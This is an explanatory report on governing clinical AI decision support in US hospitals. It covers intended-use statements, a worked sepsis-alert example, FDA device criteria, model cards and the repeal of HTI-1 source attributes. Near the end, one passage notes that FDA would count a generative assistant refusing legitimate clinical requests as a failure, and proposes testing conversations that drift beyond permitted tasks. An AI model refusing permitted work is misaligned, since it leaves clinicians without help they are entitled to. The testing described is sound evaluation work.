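# Governing AI decision support in clinical care through safety and equity reviews, clinician opt-out and intended-use documentation

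## Decision support that learns from data, and who answers for it in a hospital

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information, a prediction or a recommendation to help decide on care. Much of it is simple, such as a warning that two drugs interact, a reminder that a vaccination is due, or a standard set of orders for a patient with pneumonia. Hospitals also use tools based on statistical models fitted to the records of earlier patients. These tools estimate which patients will deteriorate on a ward or return soon after discharge, and some suggest treatment. They can be wrong in ways that nobody has documented and that a clinician cannot see on the screen. A hospital that uses them must decide what each tool is for, who checks it once it is running, and when a clinician may set it aside.

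ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from the US federal office for health information technology, uses a slightly wider definition. It covers any digital tool that provides "timely and person-specific information", including tools for patients and their caregivers. Hospital governance mostly concerns the narrower sense, in which the information goes to a clinician.

### Written rules and learned tools

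Some decision support applies rules that experts wrote. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which of these tools count as medical devices, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives the example of software that warns prescribers against giving non-selective beta-blockers to patients with asthma. These heart drugs can narrow the airways. A pharmacist can read the rule, compare it with the drug's labelling and say whether it is right. If the rule goes wrong, someone can find the faulty line and correct it.

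A learned tool has no such line. Its developers start from past patients whose outcomes they know, and a fitting procedure picks the weights that best connect the recorded facts to those outcomes. The federal definition of predictive decision support, set out in ONC's *Decision support interventions*, covers technology built on models that "derive relationships from training data" and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. ONC based the definition on how a model is made, as the law firm Mintz explained in *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so the model's complexity doesn't matter. A formula with six terms is a learned tool if its weights were set by data, while a flowchart with two hundred branches drawn by a committee of physicians is not. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and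 Interoperability* (2026), a final rule of October 2026, cut back the certification programme to which the definition belongs, but the wording still describes the technology well.

A learned relationship holds only while patients and record-keeping resemble those in the training data. Suppose a model has learned to associate an order for a lactate test with a high risk of sepsis, because physicians often order the test when they suspect sepsis. If the hospital then starts testing lactate in every emergency patient, an order no longer indicates that a physician suspects sepsis, and the model's predictions get worse even though the software has not changed.

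### Scores, classifications and recommended actions

A tool can produce a risk score, a classification or a recommended action. FDA's guidance has examples of each: software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, software that labels a skin lesion malignant or benign, and software that proposes a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

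In practice, scores, classifications and recommendations overlap. A score becomes a classification once someone picks a cut-off, and a classification amounts to a recommendation if hospital policy attaches a treatment to it. One of FDA's examples both classifies and recommends by sorting patients with chronic low back pain into conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon. The type of output still affects how people can check the tool. They can count wrong labels once they know the diagnosis, but a recommended treatment is harder to judge because nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient on the alternative.

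Urgency also affects how FDA regulates a tool. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA regulates it as a device. The agency reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It regulates stroke and sepsis alarms as devices for the same reason.

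### How widely hospitals and physicians use these tools

The most recent national figures for US hospitals come from a 2024 American Hospital Association survey, analysed for the federal government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, 71% of non-federal acute care hospitals used predictive AI inside their electronic health record, up from 66% in 2023. About nine in ten of these hospitals used it to predict risks or health trajectories for inpatients. Roughly 45% used a model to recommend treatments, or about a third of all hospitals.

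Use of predictive AI varied widely around the average. Among hospitals in a multi-hospital system, 86% used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Use also differed by record system, at 90% of the market leader's customers and 50% of other hospitals. These figures should be treated as approximate because only about half of the hospitals approached answered the survey, although Chang and colleagues weighted the results for non-response. The figures are also two years old. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, was less common. In the same survey, 31.5% of hospitals had it in their health record and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

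The share of physicians who reported actually using AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 48% in 2024 and 72% in 2026, though the 2026 questionnaire listed two more kinds of application than before. The 2026 figure comes from the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which questioned 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. The association's summary and Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026), a legal guide, instead present the commonly cited figure of 81% as the share who use AI professionally. Reported use is the better measure, because the 81% adds the 72% who had at least one AI application in their practice to the 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered.

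Most of that use is not clinical decision support. The most common application, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, which is not patient-specific unless the physician asks about a particular patient. Documentation came next. Of the leading uses, assistive diagnosis is the closest to decision support, and its share rose from 12% in 2024 to 17%. These shares may already be too low. In *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, Vaidya (2026) reported in November on a newer survey in which physicians' use of AI had risen sharply during the year, with many using it to make clinical decisions.

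### A sepsis alert in numbers

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure that occurs when the body damages its own tissues in response to an infection. Delaying treatment is dangerous, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. Sepsis is therefore an obvious target for prediction software.

A hypothetical hospital has 10,000 admissions a year, 500 of them with sepsis. A machine-learning tool reads each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, computes a risk score and alerts the nurse and physician when the score passes a set value. Over the year it alerts on 1,500 admissions, and 300 of those patients have sepsis.

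| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| No alert | 200 | 8,300 | 8,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Here it flags 300 of 500 septic patients, or 60%, and misses the other 200. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, here 300 of 1,500, or 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the condition who trigger an alert, here 1,200 of 9,500, or about 12.6%.

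People easily confuse the last two. Four in five alerts are false, even though the false-positive rate is only 12.6%, because patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by nineteen to one. Overall accuracy is even more misleading. The tool classifies 86% of the 10,000 admissions correctly, but software that never alerted would classify 95% correctly and miss every patient with sepsis.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false-positive rate and *p* for the share of patients who have the condition,

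positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For the hospital above, this gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.12), or 20%. If a hospital where only 2% of admissions involve sepsis uses the same software, and sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same, positive predictive value drops to about 9%. Staff there answer about eleven alerts for each septic patient they find.

The threshold is the value set to trigger an alert. Suppose a lower threshold would produce 3,000 alerts and catch 400 of the 500 septic patients. Sensitivity would rise to 80% and positive predictive value would fall to 13%. If a higher threshold produced 600 alerts and caught 200 of the patients, sensitivity would be 40% and positive predictive value 33%. Going from 1,500 alerts to 3,000 finds 100 more septic patients and adds 1,400 false alerts, or fourteen for every extra patient found. Whether that is worthwhile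 depends on the harm from a missed case, the burden of a needless work-up, and how many nurses are on the ward at night, as well as on the statistics.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcomes. Among the 1,500 patients with alerts, there were 300 actual cases. If their average predicted risk was 20%, the predictions implied 300 cases, so the model was well calibrated on average for that group. If their average predicted risk was 40%, the predictions implied 600 cases, twice the actual number. The model could still rank patients well, and the table above would look the same. Poor calibration causes harm when clinicians rely on the predicted risk itself, since a physician who sees 40% may start antibiotics they would have withheld at 20%.

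### Developer, deployer, user and clinical governance

The developer is whoever designs, builds or substantially modifies a tool. For the sepsis alert, this could be the company that sells the hospital its record system, a specialist firm, or the hospital's own data team. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their record vendor, 52% used models from other companies and 50% used models they had developed themselves. These shares overlap, so many hospitals are both developers and customers. A hospital that buys a model and retrains it on its own patients also becomes a developer.

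The deployer is the hospital, clinic or practice that uses the tool in patient care. It decides which wards get the alert, who receives it and what they must do next, and it often sets the threshold. These choices can do a good deal of harm even when the model is sound. In the example, changing the threshold alone raises the number of septic patients without an alert from 100 to 300.

The user is the clinician who receives the output and acts on it, such as a physician, nurse or pharmacist. Users see the patient directly but can usually see little of how the model works. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* points out that clinicians train for years in medicine, not computation, yet are expected to understand an algorithm well enough to overrule it at the bedside. They also carry legal risk. According to Chambers, malpractice claims involving AI typically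 draw in the treating clinician, the institution and the software developer.

Clinical governance is the set of committees, policies and reporting systems by which a health organisation answers for the quality and safety of its care. Hospitals had it long before they used machine learning. Committees decide which drugs the pharmacy stocks, staff report incidents, and departments review deaths. For AI, AMIA separates a governance loop, which covers who approves a tool and on what evidence, from a learning loop, which covers who monitors it afterwards and who is responsible when the model changes. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) describes oversight of predictive models as an emerging priority for hospital boards. Most hospitals evaluate at least some of their models. Chang and colleagues found that 66% of hospitals named a dedicated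 AI committee or task force as accountable for evaluation, 60% named department leaders and 41% named IT staff. Three-quarters named more than one party, which can bring in more expertise but can also lead each party to assume that another is doing the evaluation.

### Three safeguards and the failures they address

AMIA's main objection to current practice is that having a clinician review the output is too little protection by itself. It asks for safeguards that include stated uses and limits, monitoring after deployment, and the power for clinicians to reject what a tool proposes.

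A statement of intended use records a tool's purpose, patients, users, setting, role in the decision and known limits. It is meant to prevent out-of-scope use, such as a hospital switching on the sepsis alert in a children's ward when the developer tested it only on adults.

Recurring safety and equity reviews check whether a tool still performs well enough and whether its errors or effects fall unequally on different groups of patients. Without these reviews, a hospital could keep using a tool without noticing that it has deteriorated or that it never worked for some patients.

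Clinicians are free to override a single output, or to stop using a tool altogether, so that no patient receives the wrong care because a clinician deferred to the software.

Deference of that kind is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgment or other evidence should have prevailed. FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which the clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared, and it notes that time pressure makes the bias worse. Both can happen with the sepsis alert. A physician may give antibiotics to some of the 1,200 patients who set off a false alert, and overriding the alert is the right remedy in those cases. Clinicians have no alert to override for the 200 septic patients the tool missed, so those patients depend on a clinician who keeps looking for sepsis without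 an alert and on a review that counts missed cases.

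## What a statement of intended use says and where it stops

A statement of intended use should name the tool's purpose, patients, users, setting and role in the decision, as well as the data it needs and the action that should follow its output. A line such as "detects sepsis early" gives only the purpose. Hospital staff cannot tell from it whether the tool is meant for adults or newborns, or whether they should respond to an alert by sending a nurse to the bedside or by starting antibiotics. These details matter because test results may not apply if a hospital uses the tool on different patients, in a different setting or for a different purpose than the developer tested.

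### How each part limits a test result

An accurate model can become dangerous when it is used for a different purpose. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that estimates, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The model performed well on past records, on data from other hospitals and in live use. Its team had agreed to use it to prompt early conversations about goals of care and palliative care. Someone later asked whether it could also be used to triage patients for intensive care.

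*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* includes a one-page fact sheet for an admission mortality model. The sheet rules out using the model to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit their treatment, which the paper singles out as "especially troubling". Sendak and colleagues recall a pneumonia model, described in 2015, that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die. Hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care, where they did well, and the model had learned who died under the care that patients actually received. A patient whom intensive care usually saves could therefore get a low score, and a triage team relying on that score might withhold the treatment that kept the risk low.

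Patients and setting affect the performance figures more directly. The sepsis alert's positive predictive value falls from 20% to about 9% where sepsis is less common, even if nothing else changes. Sensitivity can change too. Surgical patients often have a fever and a fast pulse for reasons other than infection, so a model tested on medical wards may be poor at telling which of them have sepsis. A ward that measures vital signs every eight hours also gives the model less data than one that measures them every two.

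Timestamps in the input data can make a model look better in testing than it would be in live use. Suppose a blood sample is taken at noon and the result arrives at two o'clock, but the stored record dates the result to noon. A test on stored records then gives the model the result two hours before it would have been available for a live alert.

Such a test also involves no users. It shows how well the score separates septic patients from others, but not whether a night nurse covering two wards will respond to the alert, or whether patients do better when someone responds. To find out, the hospital has to specify who receives the alert and what they should do, and then study what happens.

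### Actual use, out-of-scope use and general warnings

The actual use of a tool can depart from its intended use without anyone deciding that it should. Physicians at the hypothetical hospital might start to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient does not have sepsis. Of the 8,500 admissions without an alert, 200 (2.4%) involved sepsis, compared with 5% of all admissions. Patients without an alert therefore had roughly half the average risk, a reduction far too small to justify sending home a patient who looks ill.

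A use is out of scope if the documentation warns against it or if nobody has tested the tool for it. A good statement of intended use separates these two cases. A hospital should keep an alert out of intensive care if the developer knows it fails there, but can run a test if nobody has tried it there.

General warnings are much less useful than specific ones. "This tool does not replace clinical judgment" applies equally to every patient, so it gives a clinician no reason to distrust one score more than another. Sendak and colleagues' example label for a sepsis model includes a warning against using the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, which a nurse can check for in the chart.

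### A one-page statement for the sepsis alert

The hypothetical hospital's statement might look like this. Several of its fields, such as the version and the target population, also appear in *Model Facts* (2025), the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's blank form for describing clinical models. The performance figures come from the earlier calculations, and the other details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
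|---|---|
| Tool and version | Ward sepsis alert, version 2.1, in use since 1 September 2026 |
| Owner | Chair of the sepsis committee; technical contact, head of clinical informatics |
| Purpose | To prompt earlier bedside assessment for possible sepsis |
| Patients | Inpatients aged 18 or over on general medical and surgical wards |
| Excluded patients | Children; pregnant patients; patients in intensive care; patients already treated for sepsis during this stay |
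| Users | Ward nurse and covering physician |
| Input data | Age, vital signs, white cell count, creatinine, lactate |
| Output | Estimated risk of sepsis during this stay, updated with each new result |
| Threshold | Alert at an estimated risk of 10% or more |
| Role in the decision | Advisory. The alert places no orders. Its absence does not rule out sepsis |
| Expected action | Nurse repeats vital signs within 15 minutes; physician assesses the patient within 30 minutes and records a decision |
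| Performance | In 10,000 adult admissions here: found 300 of 500 septic patients (60%); 300 of 1,500 alerts correct (20%) |
| Known failure modes | Risk too low when blood results are missing or more than 24 hours old; too high on the first day after major surgery; unreliable if the hospital changes when it orders lactate |
| Not tested | Emergency department; effect on deaths or length of stay |
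| Next review | 1 March 2027, or sooner if the version, threshold or lactate policy changes |

The performance figures apply only to version 2.1 at a threshold of 10%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to catch more cases, it needs new figures and a new statement. The owner is listed by job title, so the entry stays correct if the person in that job resigns. The failure modes listed are ones a clinician can notice at the bedside, such as a missing blood result.

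Writing down a limit does not enforce it. The hospital can and should program the record system to suppress the alert for anyone under 18, but it has no similar way to stop a tired physician from feeling reassured when no alert appears.

### When US law treats the software as a medical device

Intended use also has legal force. US law defines a medical device partly by what it is for, so software intended to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease can be a device even though it has no physical form. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of that definition. To qualify, software must meet four conditions, which FDA calls criteria:

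1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
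4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first two conditions concern inputs, and it can be hard to tell medical information from a pattern. A single blood glucose result is medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. FDA does not generally count routine vital signs taken at separate encounters as a pattern, but it does count hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings that software analyses for signs of deterioration. How often a ward records vital signs could therefore decide whether a warning tool meets the first condition. The sepsis alert is a device either way because, in FDA's view, it fails the third condition by giving a specific diagnostic output and the fourth because the decision is urgent.

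The third condition also rules out tools that advise patients or their caregivers. For the fourth, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The output should also alert the clinician to missing or unexpected data for the patient.

A clear statement of intended use is not enough to satisfy the fourth condition. In one FDA example, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases from ten sites to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. The labelling identifies the use, users and patients, and the decision is not urgent. FDA would still regulate the software as a device because the developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, the make-up of the datasets or the variables behind a recommendation.

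FDA's current guidance dates from January 2026 and replaced a version from 2022. The main change is that FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The earlier version required a list of options even when only one made clinical sense, according to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington. However, FDA has not changed its reading of the statute or defined "clinically appropriate".

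FDA also moved its test for urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth. It reissued the guidance on 29 January to remove wording left over from the test's old position. In the webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), two FDA officials confirmed that the agency still considers urgency. The move makes little practical difference, and FDA still does not say when a decision becomes urgent.

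The FDA guidance mentions AI and machine learning only as an example of a method that a label might name, and Covington describes it as silent on AI. FDA wants recommendations to be based on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. Covington notes that the guidance does not address tools built on proprietary algorithms or new kinds of data. Many machine-learning tools are built this way, so their developers have to guess how FDA would treat them.

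For a hospital, an exemption means that FDA has not reviewed the software as a device. It is no evidence that the software works.

### Model cards, Model Facts and the CHAI card

Developers and hospitals have several templates for recording intended use. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany any trained model. One of the card's nine sections covers intended use, including primary uses, primary users and out-of-scope uses. The idea for listing out-of-scope uses came from warning labels on food and toys. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups and for combinations of groups, such as older women. Their worked examples were a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments, and the template has no field for a clinical workflow.

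Sendak and colleagues wrote their one-page Model Facts label for clinicians who use a model's output. It includes directions for use and specific warnings. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere needs a new label with results from its own patients. Sendak and colleagues want a committee to approve that label, much as hospital committees already approve drugs.

They are also wary of the area under the curve (AUC), the statistic developers most often report. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. It doesn't account for how common the condition is, so a nurse cannot tell from it how many alerts will be false. Sendak and colleagues presented the label as a starting point that still needed rigorous testing. Duke has since revised it to match federal transparency rules, as the Duke Institute for Health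 Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* explains.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose working group included hospitals and technology companies, produced a longer template. It is meant to cover a whole system, meaning the model, the infrastructure and the people in the workflow (CHAI, 2024). The developer, which may be a vendor or a hospital, reports results for usefulness, fairness and safety. For each result, the developer states whether the test data came from the same population as the training data, from a different one, or from the institution itself. CHAI designed the template to support the 31 source attributes, which are facts about a predictive tool that a 2024 federal rule required certified health-record software to make available.

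CHAI advises developers to reissue the card when the directions for use change, a new risk emerges, performance shifts significantly or the model's structure or training changes. It also suggests that hospitals ask for an updated card every year. The card is still a draft two years after its first release, according to CHAI's *Applied Model Card*, although a public registry already has completed examples, including one for Aidoc's software for flagging bleeding in the brain.

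The CHAI card is better suited to a purchasing committee than to ward staff. A hospital could require the card from the vendor and then write its own one-page statement of intended use, since the vendor cannot know the hospital's threshold, staffing or named owner.

### An adult score applied to children

Suppose the hypothetical hospital opens a children's ward and someone switches on the sepsis alert there. Healthy infants have faster pulses and breathing than adults, so a model trained on adults may flag healthy infants as ill. Children in shock can also keep a normal blood pressure until late, so the model could miss them.

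Suppose the ward has 1,000 admissions a year, ten of them with sepsis. If sensitivity stays at 60% but the false-positive rate rises to 40%, the alert would flag six of the ten septic children and produce 396 false alerts. Staff would answer 67 alerts for each septic child they find, compared with five on the adult wards.

The hospital should block the alert for children and look for a tool that its developer tested on children. It could also run the adult model silently, recording scores without showing them to staff, and compare the scores with patients' outcomes. A small ward will learn little this way, because if the model catches six of ten septic children in a year, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 26% to 88%. To narrow that range, the hospital would need several years of records or data from other hospitals. If the developer retrains the model on data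 that includes children, the hospital should treat the result as a new version that needs its own test results. CHAI lists adding children to the training data among the changes that call for a new model card.

### A risk score reused to set staffing

A nursing manager might add up the sepsis scores on each ward and assign more nurses where the total is high. This changes the purpose, user and action, although the software and patients are the same. Nobody has tested whether sepsis risk predicts nursing workload, and there is good reason to doubt it. If the scores imply 2.5 expected cases on a surgical ward and 0.5 on a stroke ward of the same size, staffing in proportion to risk would give the surgical ward five times as many nurses. But stroke patients may need help to eat, turn and reach the toilet, which the sepsis score does not measure.

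The problem with the mortality model can recur here. Patients on a closely watched ward may have low scores partly because nurses catch problems early, so a manager who cuts staff because of those scores removes one reason their risk was low.

FDA may have no role in this staffing use. Faruq and Deoras note that the Cures Act has a separate exclusion for software that provides administrative support to a health care facility, and staffing software could fall under it. The hospital would then have to review the use itself. It can write a second intended-use statement for staffing, with a separate owner and nursing hours as the predicted outcome. It can also test on past shifts whether the scores improve on the existing method. If it goes ahead, it can set a minimum number of nurses for each ward and use the scores only to add staff above that minimum.

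### A general-purpose language model

A general-purpose language model can summarise a chart, explain a guideline, draft a letter and suggest a diagnosis through the same text box. No single statement of purpose covers all these uses precisely enough to test. CHAI's card is meant only for a product with a defined use in health care, not for such a model on its own. FDA takes a similar view in its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished device, and evaluating only the underlying model would not be enough.

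Even a finished product can go beyond its intended use. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that a conversation may begin with general information and become more directive as it goes on. A physician might ask the hospital's assistant to summarise a patient's notes, then whether to start a blood thinner. The second answer would be treatment advice, and testing the assistant's summaries would not show whether that advice is sound. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a consultancy's account, FDA would judge an output by its substance, so adding a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive.

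A hospital can document the uses of a model instead of the model itself. It lists the tasks it permits and writes a statement for each that gives the model version, the model's standing instructions, the records the model can read and the check the user must make. For discharge summaries, the treating physician might have to compare every drug and dose with the medication chart before signing. For treatment advice, the entry might be "not permitted until tested".

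The hospital can then test the assistant with conversations that start on a permitted task and drift away from it. Innolitics reports that FDA's paper proposes such tests and would also count refusing legitimate requests as a failure. Reviewing a sample of real conversations would show what staff ask. The contract should require notice before the vendor changes the underlying model, because a change could invalidate the tests even if the product's name and screen stay the same.

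This approach has gaps because staff will ask questions that nobody foresaw, and some will use public chatbots on their own phones, where the hospital can set a policy but cannot see what happens. FDA has not settled the rules either. Its paper is not guidance, and Covington notes that it leaves open which functions count as devices. The paper drew hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that provider groups want FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate them. Developers can test the products they sell, but only the hospital knows which tasks its staff have started using them for.

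## Who must supply the documentation, and who reads it

A hospital can write its own threshold and staffing rules into a statement of intended use, but only the developer knows which patients supplied the training data or how the model performed in testing. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required many US developers to disclose such facts. After that requirement ends on 28 December 2026, hospitals will have to ask for the information or require it in their contracts.

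### What HTI-1 required of developers

The rule is known as HTI-1 because it was the first in a series titled "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability". ONC (2024) published it on 9 January 2024 and gave developers until the end of that year to comply. It works through a federal certification programme that sets standards for health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Mintz reported that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified software.

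Certified software had to make 31 source attributes, in nine groups, available to users for each predictive tool its developer supplied. People on both sides of the later dispute call this set a model card.

| Group | Number | What the developer had to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | Name and contact details; who paid for development; the value the tool produces; whether that value is a prediction, a classification or something else |
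| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
| Cautions | 2 | Tasks, situations or patients to avoid; known risks and limits |
| Training data | 4 | Rules for including and excluding patients; demographic and social variables used as inputs; how representative the data were; how relevant they are to the setting of use |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Approach to making the output fair; steps taken to reduce bias |
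| Outside validation | 4 | Where the testing took place, who did it, on which patients and how |
| Performance | 5 | Validity and fairness on data from the training source; the same two on outside data; studies of the effect on outcomes |
| Monitoring | 4 | How and how often someone checks validity and fairness; results for each on local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects problems with performance |

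According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary from the health-technology association HIMSS, the descriptions had to be in plain language and available to users through direct display, drill-down or a link. Developers also had to analyse and reduce the risks of their predictive tools, and keep both the attributes and their risk practices up to date.

A card could meet the rule and still leave out a lot. A developer that had never tested its model on outside data could state that no information was available. The rule also let the developer choose the performance statistic, so a card could report an AUC and omit false alerts. The 31 attributes do not include the alert threshold or the action expected of staff. Even a complete card for the sepsis alert would not have shown that staff at the hypothetical hospital would have to answer 1,500 alerts a year.

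### Which tools the rule covered

HTI-1 covered predictive tools from developers of certified software, whatever technique the tools used. Sepsis and readmission scores were typical examples. Large language models would probably also be covered if one of these developers supplied them to support decisions, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI*.

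DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) pointed out that the rule did not apply to health care software in general. If the hypothetical hospital got its sepsis alert from its record vendor, the vendor had to supply the attributes, but a specialist firm that sold the same alert directly to the hospital did not. Certified software had to give users a place to record the attributes of tools from other sources, but the rule did not require anyone to fill it in.

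Some governance staff read the rule more broadly. *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to a handbook for academic medical centres, treats a readmission model that a hospital built for itself as covered, and concludes that the hospital must be able to produce all 31 attributes. Being able to produce them is sensible practice, but the federal rule does not require it.

The gap was large because many hospitals use their record vendor's models alongside models from other companies or models they built themselves. These hospitals had federally required documentation for some tools but not for others used on the same wards.

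### How HTI-5 removes both duties

In December 2025, ONC (2025) proposed removing the source attributes and the risk-management requirement as part of HTI-5, a broader deregulatory rule. The final rule came out on 26 October 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January 2027. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report on the rule by GAO, the congressional watchdog, confirms both dates. As of early December 2026, the old duties still apply for about three more weeks.

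ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but it removed 14, revised seven and left 39 unchanged. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, described the result as significantly scaled back. The final rule still removed model cards, although a large majority of the public comments on their removal were opposed, according to Nonalgorithmic's essay on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The EHR Association (2026), which represents record-software developers, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations, though its statement did not single out model cards.

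Part of the reason for the proposal was political. When ONC adopted HTI-1, it cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on the risks of AI. President Trump revoked both in January 2025, then issued a new order directing agencies to revisit actions taken under the AI order. In a letter opposing the proposal, the California Department of Justice (2026) replied that an executive order cannot by itself justify changing a regulation, and cited federal court decisions in support.

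ONC also argued that clinicians rarely open model cards, so the cards do little to protect patients and therefore don't justify their cost to developers. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

### How often anyone opened a card

The evidence that clinicians rarely open the cards came mainly from developers, who told ONC that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use source attributes during care. Developers pay for the cards, so they have an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible. A nurse who has 15 minutes to repeat a patient's vital signs will not read 31 entries first. Nonalgorithmic criticizes the removal but agrees that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside.

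ONC went further and said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. That shows very little about actual use, because hospitals had had the attributes for less than a year when ONC published its proposal, and vendors and hospitals have little reason to publish their access logs. Elsewhere in the proposal, ONC used developers' counts to show that clinicians use a different function, which reconciles a patient's medication lists. Customers of Epic, a large record vendor, had reconciled 66 million medications with it. ONC could have asked developers for similar counts on source attributes, but it reported none.

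California's letter has no count of readers either. It cites a CHAI survey of its members that received more than 150 responses. About 90% of respondents rated AI transparency as important, but people can value information without reading it, and these respondents belonged to an organisation that promotes model cards.

*Integrating Predictive Models Into Care* gives a better idea of what clinicians would want to read. The researchers worked through a prototype label with 46 clinicians and other stakeholders at an academic medical centre, and interviewed ten experts about equity. Participants wanted to know who had developed the model, who used it, how it worked, and whether it had been peer reviewed. Several of these items are among the 31 attributes. The study did not measure whether clinicians would look them up during a shift.

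It is also unclear how much the cards contained. Before HTI-1, a major record vendor's documentation for its most commonly used models left out much of what published guidelines ask developers to report. Neither ONC's proposal nor California's letter reports how many of the 31 attributes developers filled in once the rule applied, or how often they answered "not available". Those numbers would have been easy to collect from a sample of cards and would have shown whether the rule had improved on the earlier documentation.

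### Whether an unread card can protect patients

A card could protect patients even if no clinician ever opened it. Suppose the hypothetical hospital's AI committee reads on the card that the developer tested the sepsis alert only on adults, and has the IT department block the alert on the children's ward. The committee would then protect all 1,000 children admitted there each year by reading the card once.

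According to Nonalgorithmic, several public comments argued that the real readers are the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. Those teams can ask for the card before a tool goes live and later compare the vendor's promises with the tool's performance. ONC's original economic case also relied on such readers, because ONC expected hospitals to choose more accurate models once they could see how developers had built and tested them.

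ONC's complaint about missing evidence covers administrators as well as doctors and nurses. ONC concluded that it had wrongly assumed source attributes would help organisations decide whether to adopt a tool. It also said it knew of no public evidence that the requirement had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data. To answer that, supporters of the cards need examples of committees using them.

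The evidence that hospitals act on this documentation is indirect. The handbook for academic medical centres lists source attributes among the documents a hospital must collect before it accepts a clinical AI tool. The California Department of Justice reports that 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, have used CHAI's voluntary model card. Both sources suggest that governance teams want the information, but neither identifies a tool that a hospital rejected, restricted or retested because of information in a card.

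California's strongest evidence comes from its inquiry into hospital algorithms, which began in August 2022. Many hospitals told the state that they relied on the vendor's word that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally could not see how vendors had modelled the data, because vendors treated important details as proprietary. Some hospitals had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. The inquiry began more than two years before source attributes became available, so it offers evidence that hospitals lacked information but little evidence that the cards supplied it.

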